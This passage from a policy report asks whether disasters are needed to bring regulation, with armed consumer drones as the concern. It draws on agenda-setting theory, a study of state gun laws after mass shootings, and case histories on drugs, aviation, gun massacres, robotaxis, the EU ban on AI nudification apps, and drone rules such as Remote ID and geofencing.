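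Stuart Russell, who defended the premise of *Slaughterbots*, says he heard a version of the argument from the head of an AI company, whom he does not name. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell told a 2026 summit in India that this person thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine, "because that would get governments to regulate". Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* quotes a fuller account that Russell gave on a podcast. In it, the executive did not expect governments to step in "until there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and considered this the best case because the alternative was a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later.

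The two accounts agree on the main point, but both are Russell's recollection of a private conversation. They are decent evidence that someone senior in the industry thinks this way, but not evidence of that person's exact words. Russell also says that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to stop developing more powerful AI, but only if everyone else does. If so, regulation faces another obstacle besides organised opposition, because a company may be willing to accept a rule but unwilling to restrain itself while its rivals carry on.

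Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, made a similar prediction in November 2026. He told the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He meant an AI-powered attack on electricity supplies, which he thought "may be enough to make people really pay attention". This prediction is more cautious than Russell's account, because people can pay attention to a problem without regulating it.

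Neither man was talking about drones, and no recorded small-drone incident has come close to the scale of Chernobyl. The argument applies to drones only if a much smaller disaster would be enough to bring regulation.

### Four explanations of sudden change

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered one of the most influential explanations in a 1984 book. He built on the idea that problems, solutions and decision-makers often exist separately and come together unpredictably, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces to work from 1972. Kingdon described three "streams", summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The problem stream contains everything that competes for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have already worked out. The politics stream covers who holds power, what interest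 groups want and what politicians think the public mood is.

The streams usually flow separately. When they come together, a "policy window" opens, and someone who has promoted a proposal for years can present it as the answer to the problem people are now discussing. Officials can also learn about a problem from statistics, but Kingdon thought that statistics were often not enough without a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. It can't supply a rule that nobody has thought of, and it may not persuade people in power who dislike a proposed rule.

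Kingdon called this kind of push a focusing event. Thomas Birkland proposed a narrower definition in 1997, and argues in a 2018 work that Kingdon's original description was too broad. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which gives officials little chance to agree among themselves on how to describe the problem.

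Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much influence one will have. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Birkland's related article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), such an event tends to change which issues dominate discussion and to mobilise interest groups. Some groups try to widen the issue, for instance by treating the event as a sign of a general failure, while others try to contain it, perhaps by calling the event a freak accident. Whether the law changes depends partly on which side is better prepared.

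Even an event that kills an enormous number of people may not fit Birkland's definition. DeLeo and colleagues examined the COVID-19 pandemic, which had killed more than two million people by early 2021. They counted mentions of infectious diseases in the New York Times and in the record of congressional debates from 1995 to 2020, and also studied the American response in detail. The pandemic profoundly changed what journalists and politicians discussed. But it unfolded slowly, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one place. The researchers concluded that it was not a classic focusing event and that governments had not yet learned much from it that they could apply to similar dangers.

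The civilian deaths in Ukraine also fit Birkland's definition poorly, because most of the world learns of them as a monthly statistic about a war that was already going on. One attack that killed ten people at an American football match would fit it far better, although the deaths in Ukraine are much stronger evidence of what drones can do.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why a policy can stay much the same for decades and then change quickly. Usually a small circle of officials, companies and specialists runs a policy area and describes it in a way that makes outside interference seem unnecessary. Politicians have limited attention, so they leave the circle alone, and complaints lead only to small adjustments. A shock can discredit the circle's description. New people then get involved and take the issue to a committee,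 court or agency that the circle doesn't control. This attracts more attention and more newcomers, until a new arrangement is established.

If Baumgartner and Jones are right, years of ignored warnings are weak evidence that governments will go on ignoring them. According to DeLeo and colleagues, researchers who use this theory count important court rulings as shocks, as well as disasters.

Public alarm can also reinforce itself, a process that *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) calls an availability cascade. It depends on the availability heuristic: people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and examples come easily after a dramatic event. People who know little about the risk take other people's alarm as evidence that it is serious, and when they repeat the alarm, they give the next person more apparent evidence.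 Some sceptics keep quiet to protect their reputations, so the alarm looks closer to unanimous and the remaining sceptics start to doubt their own judgment.

Campaigners can set off a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein describe one common pattern, in which a group gives information to members of Congress, who hold hearings where the group testifies. Journalists report on the hearings and citizens write letters. Congress eventually passes a law, which gives the group new opportunities to campaign.

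Kuran and Sunstein worried mainly about costly rules against minor risks, and wanted civil servants better protected from sudden public demands. They accepted that a cascade can do good when people have been ignoring a real problem, but noted that it can also suppress concern about a serious danger if the prevailing view is that there is nothing to worry about. Public alarm is therefore a poor guide to the size of a risk. Sightings of unarmed drones over stadiums could cause much more alarm than hundreds of deaths in a distant war.

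### What happened to gun laws after mass shootings

American gun laws provide an unusually good test because the country has 50 state legislatures and many mass shootings. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014, along with 169 mass shootings. A shooting qualified if it was unconnected with gangs, drugs or other crime and killed at least four people other than the attacker, at least three of whom were not the attacker's relatives or partners.

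They compared legislation before and after each shooting with legislation in other states over the same period. Nobody can predict where a mass shooting will happen, so a consistent difference is probably an effect of the shootings. In simplified form, their model was:

expected number of bills = exp(state + year + state's own trend + β × shooting in the previous year + other factors)

Because exp is the exponential function, a mass shooting multiplies the expected number of firearm bills by e^β. The researchers estimated this multiplier at about 1.15, so a mass shooting led to about 15 per cent more firearm bills in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by about 2.3 per cent.

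Mass shootings caused about 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths. Luca and colleagues estimated that one death in a mass shooting has as much effect on the number of bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. They call this estimate imprecise, and it may partly reflect differences between the victims. Still, it strongly suggests that legislators respond more to dramatic deaths than to the total number of deaths.

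The kind of law that followed depended on the party in power. The table compares the year after a mass shooting with other years. "Not significant" means the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

| Outcome | Republican-controlled legislature | Democrat-controlled legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not significant |
| Firearm laws passed | 32% more | 7% more, not significant |
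| Laws that loosened restrictions | 115% more | Fewer, not significant |
| Laws that tightened restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The shootings therefore brought attention and new laws, but not reliably stricter ones. Republican legislators often argued that armed citizens could stop an attacker. Florida, for example, let teachers carry guns in schools after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School. Luca and colleagues also point out that gun-rights supporters were better organised than gun-control supporters and more likely to write letters or give money.

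The one exception was shootings that killed ten or more people, which led to significantly more laws tightening restrictions, under both parties. This could mean that politicians respond differently once enough people have died, but the estimate is weak evidence because it relies on just 11 cases in which a state had such a shooting in a particular year.

The researchers hired people to judge from summaries whether each law tightened or loosened restrictions, but two readers agreed only about half the time, so the results on the direction of change use 37 per cent of the laws. Because the study compares states, it also can't detect a shooting's effect on the whole country. In a later article, Poliquin explains that major federal legislation would probably need votes from at least ten Republican senators, many of whose constituents oppose gun control. He notes that none of the 30 states with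 Republican-controlled legislatures had banned assault weapons, although polls showed majority support for a ban nationally.

A deadly drone attack could divide politicians in a similar way. Some might want to restrict sales of drones or of the software that guides them. Others might prefer to give police more powers to shoot drones down, or to buy more counter-drone systems, which is the kind of lesson Goldenberg drew from the plot against the White House show. All of these could count as "regulation after a disaster", but only the limits on sales would restrict the technology.

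### Forgotten disasters and fading attention

People who believe that rules follow disasters usually start with a famous rule and look back for the disaster before it. This method misses every disaster that led to no rule. Luca and colleagues avoided the problem by starting with all the mass shootings they could find and looking at what followed. When researchers do the same for other kinds of disaster, the pattern is much weaker. DeLeo and colleagues write that many disasters don't mobilise people enough to change the political agenda, and that a single event tends not to open a policy window. Windows more often open as experience accumulates, including the experience of neighbouring places.

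Attention may also fade before a law passes. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how this usually happens. A sudden event alarms people, they discover what the solutions would cost, and they gradually lose interest. State legislatures often can't act while an event is still in the news, since most have to wait for their next session. Birkland is more optimistic than Downs, because some events lead to lasting changes, as the September 11 attacks did in aviation security.

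People may now be paying less attention to disasters than before. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares a year of Google searches for each of 18 hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after it. Searches were significantly lower during and after the pandemic, which the researchers attribute to misinformation, political polarisation and the volume of information. But each group contains only six hurricanes, storms differ in how many people they threaten, and search counts don't show whether a disaster leads to new laws. The result therefore raises only some doubt about whether the older studies still apply.

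Even when a government acts, the new law may change little. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters just give more money to existing programmes. Politicians can gain by appearing to act even if the law would not have prevented the disaster, so under the argument's fifth premise they have no particular reason to choose an effective rule.

A disaster also doesn't prove that the old rules were bad, as Coglianese and Carrigan (2012) warn in *Oversight in Hindsight*. If good rules cut the risk of a catastrophe at each of 1,000 factories to one in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would still be about 63 per cent. When one happened, people would call it a failure of regulation, though stricter rules might have cost more than they were worth.

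The cause of a disaster is often less obvious than it seems at the time. After the 2008 financial crisis, the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the Fukushima nuclear accident, many commentators blamed the conflicting duties that regulators had to balance. Carrigan challenged that explanation in a later book. Political loyalties also make it harder to agree on a cause. APPAM's *Regulatory Breakdown* (2012), the programme for a conference panel organised by Cary Coglianese, describes how the American left blamed the country's recent disasters on lax regulation while the right blamed its economic troubles on too much regulation. Coglianese argues that government can improve after a disaster only if people work out "what truly broke down" and why. He also argues that agencies can't find every risk among the hundreds of thousands of businesses they oversee.

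These objections weaken the claim that a disaster is enough to bring good regulation. They count less against the claim that a disaster is necessary, because rules might come only after disasters even if many disasters produce none. Rules that came before any disaster, such as Remote ID, are better evidence against the claim that a disaster is necessary.

### When should the argument hold?

The theories and the gun study suggest that a disaster is most likely to lead to restrictions when several conditions hold together.

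| Condition | Question to ask about a case |
|---|---|
| A sudden event | Did the public and officials learn of the harm together, or did the deaths build up slowly? |
| Victims with political influence | Did the government that could act depend on the victims or people like them? |
| Agreement about the cause | Did people blame the technology, or only the person who used it? |
| A proposal ready to use | Had someone already worked out a rule, with an organised group to promote it? |
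| A willing government | Did the people in power already favour restrictions? |
| Few chances to block it | How many parties, chambers or countries had to agree? |
| Enough time | Could the institution act before attention faded? |
| Earlier experience | Had similar events already happened there or nearby? |

The condition about victims goes further than Birkland's definition, which requires only that the harm fall on an identifiable place or community. But politicians benefit from acting only if someone rewards them, and foreign victims can't vote. A government may still respond to deaths abroad if its citizens care about them or fear being next.

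Having a proposal ready may be the condition that campaigners can influence most. Christopher Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of gun control had become better organised, so he expected well-informed advocates to be ready with specific policies whenever the issue made news. People who want to restrict armed drones could prepare in the same way, as could manufacturers who want to prevent restrictions.

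A disaster may not have caused the rule that follows it. If the rule was coming anyway, similar places without a disaster would probably have adopted it at about the same time. It also matters whether the rule restricts the technology or only funds a better response to the next attack.

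## In which other technologies did rules follow a disaster?

Disasters led to some of the most important safety laws on drugs, aircraft and guns, often within a year. Other disasters, some deadlier, led to no lasting law, and regulators have sometimes acted before anyone died. Whether rules followed a disaster depended little on how many people died.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. The FDA, the American drug regulator, notes in an official history that 1938 was "neither the first nor the last time" that Congress passed a health bill only after a medical disaster. Successes alone can't test that idea, so the table also includes failures and cases with few or no deaths. Because the set is small and hand-picked, it can help explain why disasters sometimes lead to laws, but it can't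 show how often they do.

| Case | Warnings beforehand | Deaths (excluding attackers) | Time until a new rule | What the rule did | Was a proposal ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, US, 1937 | Medical reports that the solvent was toxic | About 100 | 8 months | Made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them | Yes, but without that requirement |
| Thalidomide, US, 1962 | Birth defects abroad, linked to the drug in 1961 | Unknown; 17 American babies had birth defects | 3 months after the story reached the front page | Required proof that drugs work, and closer control of trials | Yes, mainly for other reasons |
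| Grand Canyon air collision, US, 1956 | 80 smaller mid-air collisions in six years | 128 | 26 months to the main law | Created an independent aviation agency | A planner was working on one |
| Dunblane, Britain, 1996 | A similar massacre in 1987 | 17 | Just under a year | Banned most handguns, then nearly all | Partly |
| Port Arthur, Australia, 1996 | 12 massacres in 18 years | 35 | 12 days to a national agreement | Banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns | Yes |
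| Christchurch, New Zealand, 2019 | An official review in 1997 | 51 | 26 days | Banned most semi-automatic guns | Broadly |
| Sandy Hook, US, 2012 | Many earlier shootings | 26 at the school | No major federal gun law for over nine years | – | Yes |
| Las Vegas, US, 2017 | Little attention to the device used | 60 | 14 months | Banned bump stocks, until the Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2024 | No |
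| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | Earlier minor crashes | 1 | 8 days | Suspended Uber's tests in Arizona | Not needed |
| Cruise robotaxi, California, 2023 | A crash with a fire engine | 0 | 22 days | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Not needed |
| Waymo robotaxis, California, 2026 | Earlier freeway problems that year | 0 | 6 days | Banned Waymo from the state's freeways | Not needed |
| "Nudification" apps, EU, 2026 | Similar apps since 2019 | None behind the ban | About 6 months to a law, 11 until it applied | Banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | An amendment to the AI Act was in progress |

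### Bills that were already waiting

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that treated streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its safety, because the law did not require safety tests. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

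Inspectors recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons, but the FDA could seize the product only because its label was misleading. "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to act.

Reformers had been trying to replace the old drug law since June 1933. Cavers, who helped draft the original bill, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and that the struggle was over how strong it would be. The deaths therefore did not create the law, although Ballentine is probably right that they hastened it.

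The disaster did change what the law required. Cavers says it led directly to a new provision requiring companies to show that a drug is safe before they sell it. He thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. It revealed a gap that the reformers themselves had missed, and the provision that closed the gap became a central part of American drug law. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, the provision turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones.

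It is less clear how much public anger had to do with this. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* credits outrage over the deaths with getting the law passed, but Cavers, writing within months of its passage, says the bill never attracted widespread attention. The New York Times put it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to ask what had happened to the bill. People may have been furious about the deaths without following the legislation, but politicians apparently did not need a mass campaign to add the safety provision.

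The disaster also did little for the reformers' other goals. In March 1938, months after the deaths, Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, as makers of patent medicines wanted. Apple growers, who feared stricter limits on pesticide residues, nearly won a provision for court challenges that the agriculture secretary said would make the law practically useless. Dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for years without prompting any law. Its victims were spread out over time, whereas the elixir had a single manufacturer and killed about 100 people in about two months.

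A similar bill was already before Congress when Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. Senator Estes Kefauver had started investigating drug companies in 1959 because of high prices. The industry, doctors' associations and members of his own party strongly opposed his 1961 bill, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian, John Swann.

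Doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to birth defects in late 1961. The following spring Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, told Congress about it. A couple of news reports followed, but little else happened. In July, Kefauver and his staff gave the Washington Post the story of Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had refused to approve the drug. The Post ran it on the front page, and the bill became law in October.

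The facts had barely changed between April and July, but the story now had a heroine, and Americans learned from it how narrowly they had escaped. Thalidomide caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, so a disaster that happens mostly abroad can change a country's law if voters think they could have been next. Changing the law may also require someone who has a bill to promote and knows which newspaper to contact.

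In aviation, planning started before the disaster. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Away from airports, American pilots then relied largely on seeing other aircraft in time to avoid them. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* lists 80 mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 to 1955, none of them between two large airliners. In February 1956 the head of the Flight Safety Foundation warned that "no greater evil could befall aviation" than such a collision. That same month President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan improvements.

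After the collision, Congress held hearings, increased spending and in August 1957 passed a law to modernise air traffic control. By then Curtis had recommended an independent aviation agency, but Congress did not create one until after two more collisions, both between military and civilian aircraft, in April and May 1958. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the May collision. In June, Eisenhower asked Congress to pass the legislation quickly (FAA, *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*), and he signed it on 23 August.

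The 1958 collisions probably explain the timing of the reform better than the more famous Grand Canyon collision, because they showed the danger of controlling military and civilian flights separately. *Air Law*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, also says it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress. Curtis had proposed that the agency should exist by 1959, and the FAA's *Brief History* records that it began work on 31 December 1958. The disasters may only have kept the reform on schedule, but even that mattered, because air traffic reforms had been falling behind since the late 1940s.

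### Similar shootings, different laws

Guns allow a closer comparison, because gunmen committed similar massacres in countries with very different politics. On 13 March 1996 a man killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. Law Gazette reports that he used a handgun the police had licensed him to own. By early July a petition for tighter laws had well over 700,000 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *Snowdrop Petition* (1996).

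A judge, Lord Cullen, held an inquiry and suggested disabling handguns when not in use or, if that proved impractical, banning individuals from keeping the main types. The UK Government's response, *The Public Inquiry into the Shootings at Dunblane Primary School*, went further and announced a ban on all handguns above .22 calibre, which meant destroying at least 160,000 guns, 80 per cent of those legally held. Parliament passed the ban in February 1997, and a new Labour government extended it to smaller-calibre handguns that November.

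Nine years earlier, a man had killed 16 people in the English town of Hungerford with two rifles and a pistol. Parliament then banned semi-automatic rifles but left handguns legal. AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence, reports that the Labour politician Jack Straw thought the changes of 1997 should have come after Hungerford. The death tolls were almost identical, so they can't explain why the second response was much stronger. It probably mattered that the Dunblane children were so young and that this was the second such massacre in a decade. The parties were also competing for votes in an election due by the following May.

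The distance to the next election seems to have helped Australia tighten its gun laws. John Howard had been prime minister for less than two months when a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a tourist site in Tasmania, on 28 April 1996. In the University of Sydney's *Port Arthur and the battle for tougher gun laws* (2021), the campaigner Rebecca Peters says Howard might have worried about losing seats if an election had been near. The effect of an approaching election presumably depends on which voters a government is afraid of losing.

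Port Arthur was the 13th massacre in Australia in 18 years with at least five victims, according to The Conversation's *The arguments that carried Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*. The previous 12 had not produced strict national gun laws, but they had given campaigners years to prepare. On 10 May 1996, Howard (1996) announced that the states and territories had agreed to ban automatic and semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and to adopt a national approach to licensing and registration. A national committee had recommended very similar measures in 1990.

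Australia's gun reform is an exception to the idea that reforms succeed only when few people can block them. According to the National Archives of Australia, gun law was mainly a matter for the states, so Howard had to persuade each of them while farmers and recreational shooters protested. He succeeded partly because most Australians supported tighter laws. A month before the massacre, his attorney-general had said he meant to pursue uniform gun laws, so some reform might have come anyway. But earlier politicians had tried and failed, and a reform this strict would have been unlikely without the massacre.

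New Zealand's parliament acted faster still after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019. Within four weeks it had banned most semi-automatic guns by 119 votes to one. An official review in 1997 had recommended much stricter controls, but governments had largely ignored it. New Zealand has only one chamber of parliament and no states, so a government with a majority can pass a law very quickly.

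The United States had proposals ready too. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April the Senate voted on a bill to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and online. The bill won 54 votes to 46 but needed 60 under the Senate's rules. A ban on assault weapons, similar to one that had been in force from 1994 to 2004, got only 40 votes.

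Some states acted after Sandy Hook where Congress failed to. New York tightened its gun laws within five weeks, and Connecticut within four months. Congress passed its first major gun law in almost three decades in June 2022, a month after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas. The law added checks on buyers under 21 and money for mental health services, but banned no weapons. Sandy Hook may have made it slightly more likely, but the delay of nearly ten years makes the connection hard to establish.

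The Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, the deadliest by a single gunman in modern American history, led to a ban on bump stocks that didn't last. The gunman killed 60 people with rifles fitted with the devices, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. Even the National Rifle Association said bump stocks should face more regulation, but Congress did not change the law. Instead, the Justice Department decided that the existing ban on machine guns covered them, although its own experts had repeatedly concluded that it did not.

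The Justice Department's rule banning bump stocks took effect in March 2019. In June 2024 the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three, because a rifle with a bump stock still fires only one shot for each movement of the trigger and so doesn't meet Congress's definition of a machine gun. The court did not rule out a ban by Congress. A short act of Congress in 2017 would very probably have solved the problem, but the department reinterpreted an old act instead.

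### Acting before many people die

American regulators also largely prevented a thalidomide disaster at home. The 1938 law required the manufacturer to show that the drug was safe, and Kelsey repeatedly refused its application because the evidence was too weak. Companies were selling thalidomide in more than 40 countries at the time. The United States still had 17 known cases, partly because the manufacturer had given the drug to nearly 20,000 patients in what it described as research. But by using her existing power to refuse the application, Kelsey had prevented far more harm than a new law could have in 1962.

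California's regulators have similar power over driverless cars. In 2012, when such cars were still experimental, the state passed a law that required its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for them. Google, which was developing the cars, supported the law. According to the FAA's history, aviation industry leaders also urged Congress to pass the first federal air safety law, in 1926, because they thought aircraft would not reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

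In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, in neighbouring Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later, and Uber let its California permit lapse. Two weeks after the death, California began accepting applications to test cars with no one at the wheel, as it had already planned. Congress passed no law on self-driving cars. The death harmed Uber, but it did not make California stricter about the technology.

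In October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year afterwards.

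The DMV acted against Waymo, Google's sister company, after even less harm. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway on 5 November. A video also showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were slowing traffic on another freeway. The DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction-site incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

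The DMV could act in six days because it only had to change Waymo's permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It had already had to halt them in California earlier in 2026. Waymo says its cars crash less often than human drivers do. If that is also true on freeways, the ban could cause some crashes, although it may prevent a deadly one among construction workers.

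The European Union decided to ban "nudification" apps, which use AI to make sexual images of real people. It needed a new law to do this because the apps had no permit it could withdraw. Such apps had been available since at least 2019. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the AI model on Elon Musk's social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the international outcry. X blocked the images long before any new law applied.

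The EU was already amending its AI Act, mostly to give companies more time to meet other requirements, and added a ban to the amendment. The ban came into force in July and started to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). As with the elixir in 1937, legislators already had a suitable bill in front of them when the scandal broke. Nobody had died, but there were thousands of victims, many of them in the EU.

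### Laws that missed the cause

The most important new requirement in the 1962 drug law was proof that a drug works. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The requirement came from Kefauver's earlier hearings, where a former drug company executive had testified that some products were useless. Other parts of the law addressed the thalidomide disaster much more directly. They tightened control of drug trials, required patients' consent in most cases, and ended a system in which a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

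The new requirement was valuable anyway. FDA reviewers later found that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. It may also have done harm. For the next 20 years, people argued over whether the law was delaying access to medicines already available in other countries. The final law also left out Kefauver's original aim of lowering prices.

British legislators may have missed an important cause of the Dunblane shootings. *Firearms Licensing* (Pease and Pease, 1999) points out that the police had renewed the gunman's licence twice after his behaviour had worried officers. It argues that the 1997 law left the process of granting and revoking licences in Scotland largely unchanged. The government did accept nearly all of Cullen's recommendations on licensing, including a clearer test of fitness and two references for each applicant, but these still relied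 on the police to notice a dangerous person and act.

Scholars disagree about how well the British reforms worked, according to Smithsonian Magazine, though it counted only one mass shooting in the years that followed, in 2010. In August 2021 a man in Plymouth killed five people with a legally held shotgun. The police had taken the gun away after he assaulted two teenagers, then returned it. The handgun ban did not address this kind of failure in police licensing decisions. In New Zealand, a royal commission similarly found that the police had not properly checked the Christchurch gunman before giving him a licence. Governments can announce a ban on a type of weapon more easily than they can improve police work, and the two that moved quickly both put the ban first.

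The bans can still save lives, because a man who should not have had a licence can kill fewer people without the deadliest weapons. Australia had no massacre with five or more victims for about 20 years after Port Arthur, which is consistent with its reforms having worked. That record ended in 2018, when a man killed six members of his family in Osmington. Two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025, and New South Wales tightened its gun laws again within two weeks.

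Even a well-designed law can take years to have its full effect. In December 1960, two airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people. The new aviation agency had begun work two years earlier, but controllers still lacked much of the equipment they needed.

The EU's ban on nudification apps also has an enforcement problem. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). But NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular sites still accessible when the ban began. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained the week before the ban began that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper enforcement system. These are early figures, and some sites may close. Still, the ban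 is likely to work better against a large company such as X than against a small website that can move abroad.

### Why some disasters changed the law

The number of deaths did not determine whether rules followed or how strict they were. The Las Vegas shooting killed more people than the one at Dunblane but did not lead to a stronger law, and Waymo is no longer on California's freeways despite few, if any, deaths. Britain banned most handguns after 17 people were killed at Dunblane, so a disaster doesn't have to approach the scale of Chernobyl to bring regulation. Warnings don't explain the difference either, because nearly every case had some. Reformers had a proposal in most of the cases where rules followed, but so did the senators who failed to get one passed after Sandy Hook.

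The clearest difference is that leaders of the main parties in Britain, Australia and New Zealand backed tighter gun laws after the massacres there, whereas most Republican senators opposed them after Sandy Hook and had enough votes to block them. Many governments can agree quickly if none of them wants to be seen refusing, as happened in Australia, so a large, determined minority with a veto is a much bigger obstacle than the number of governments that have to agree.

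Opponents' interests also mattered. Airlines needed passengers to trust them, and Cavers thought food and drug companies stopped short of blocking the 1938 bill entirely because they feared losing customers' goodwill. Gun-rights groups had less to lose by fighting, because many of their supporters saw the proposed laws as a bigger threat than bad publicity.

Regulators that already had power over a product did not need a disaster to act. The FDA refused thalidomide and the DMV banned Waymo from freeways under existing laws. The FDA owed its power to the elixir deaths of 1937, but California gave the DMV its power before driverless cars had killed anyone. California's law is good evidence that governments can regulate before anyone dies, at least when a company wants official permission and will accept rules to get it.

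Armed consumer drones are harder to regulate than self-driving taxis. California could take every Waymo off its freeways by changing one permit, because one company runs all the cars. A regulator has no such control over a drone that someone bought last year and has since modified at home.

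## What rules have governments made for drones, and what prompted them?

Most of the main drone rules did not follow a deadly drone attack in the country that made them. Some governments acted after drones disrupted airports. Others feared Russia or China, wanted to help their own manufacturers, or were about to host a football World Cup. The newest rules mostly specify who may stop a drone. Rules on what people may buy are rarer, and hardly any of them deal with AI.

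### Remote ID and geofencing

Congress told the FAA in July 2016 to develop a way to identify drones from a distance. Airline pilots were reporting more and more drones near their aircraft, and police could rarely find whoever was flying them. The FAA published its Remote ID rule in January 2021 and began enforcing it against drone pilots in March 2024. It published a second rule the same day as Remote ID, allowing more flights over people and at night, so it was trying to accommodate a growing industry as well as prevent accidents.

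A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts its own location and that of its control station, according to IANS's *US Justice Department clarifies police powers in detecting drones* (2026). Owners of other drones can add a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's location, but they have to keep the drone in sight.

Geofencing has a weaker legal basis. Paterson and Khalil list the American Remote ID rule among those that require geofencing, along with rules in the EU, Britain and Japan, but the American rule only requires drones to broadcast their identity and location. Many new drones sold in the EU must warn their pilots about restricted areas, but they don't have to block flights into them.

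DJI therefore built its barriers largely by choice. It blocked flights over central Washington after a government employee crashed one of its drones on the White House lawn in January 2015. In January 2025, days after a small drone damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, it replaced most of its American barriers with warnings. It completed this move away from barriers with the worldwide change it announced in November 2025.

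The company justified dropping geofencing by arguing that pilots should be responsible for where they fly, and that regulators could now use Remote ID to find those who broke the rules. But a Remote ID broadcast can help police find a pilot only once the drone is in the air, whereas geofencing can keep a careless pilot from taking off at all.

The American government meanwhile tried to make geofencing easier. The executive order *Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty* (Federal Register, 2025), issued in June 2025, gave the FAA 180 days to publish flight restrictions online in a format that geofencing software could use, but it did not require manufacturers to use the data.

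### Gatwick and British police powers

Drone sightings closed London's Gatwick airport for long periods between 19 and 21 December 2018. The closures affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers, but nobody was injured. Police never found a drone or the person flying it.

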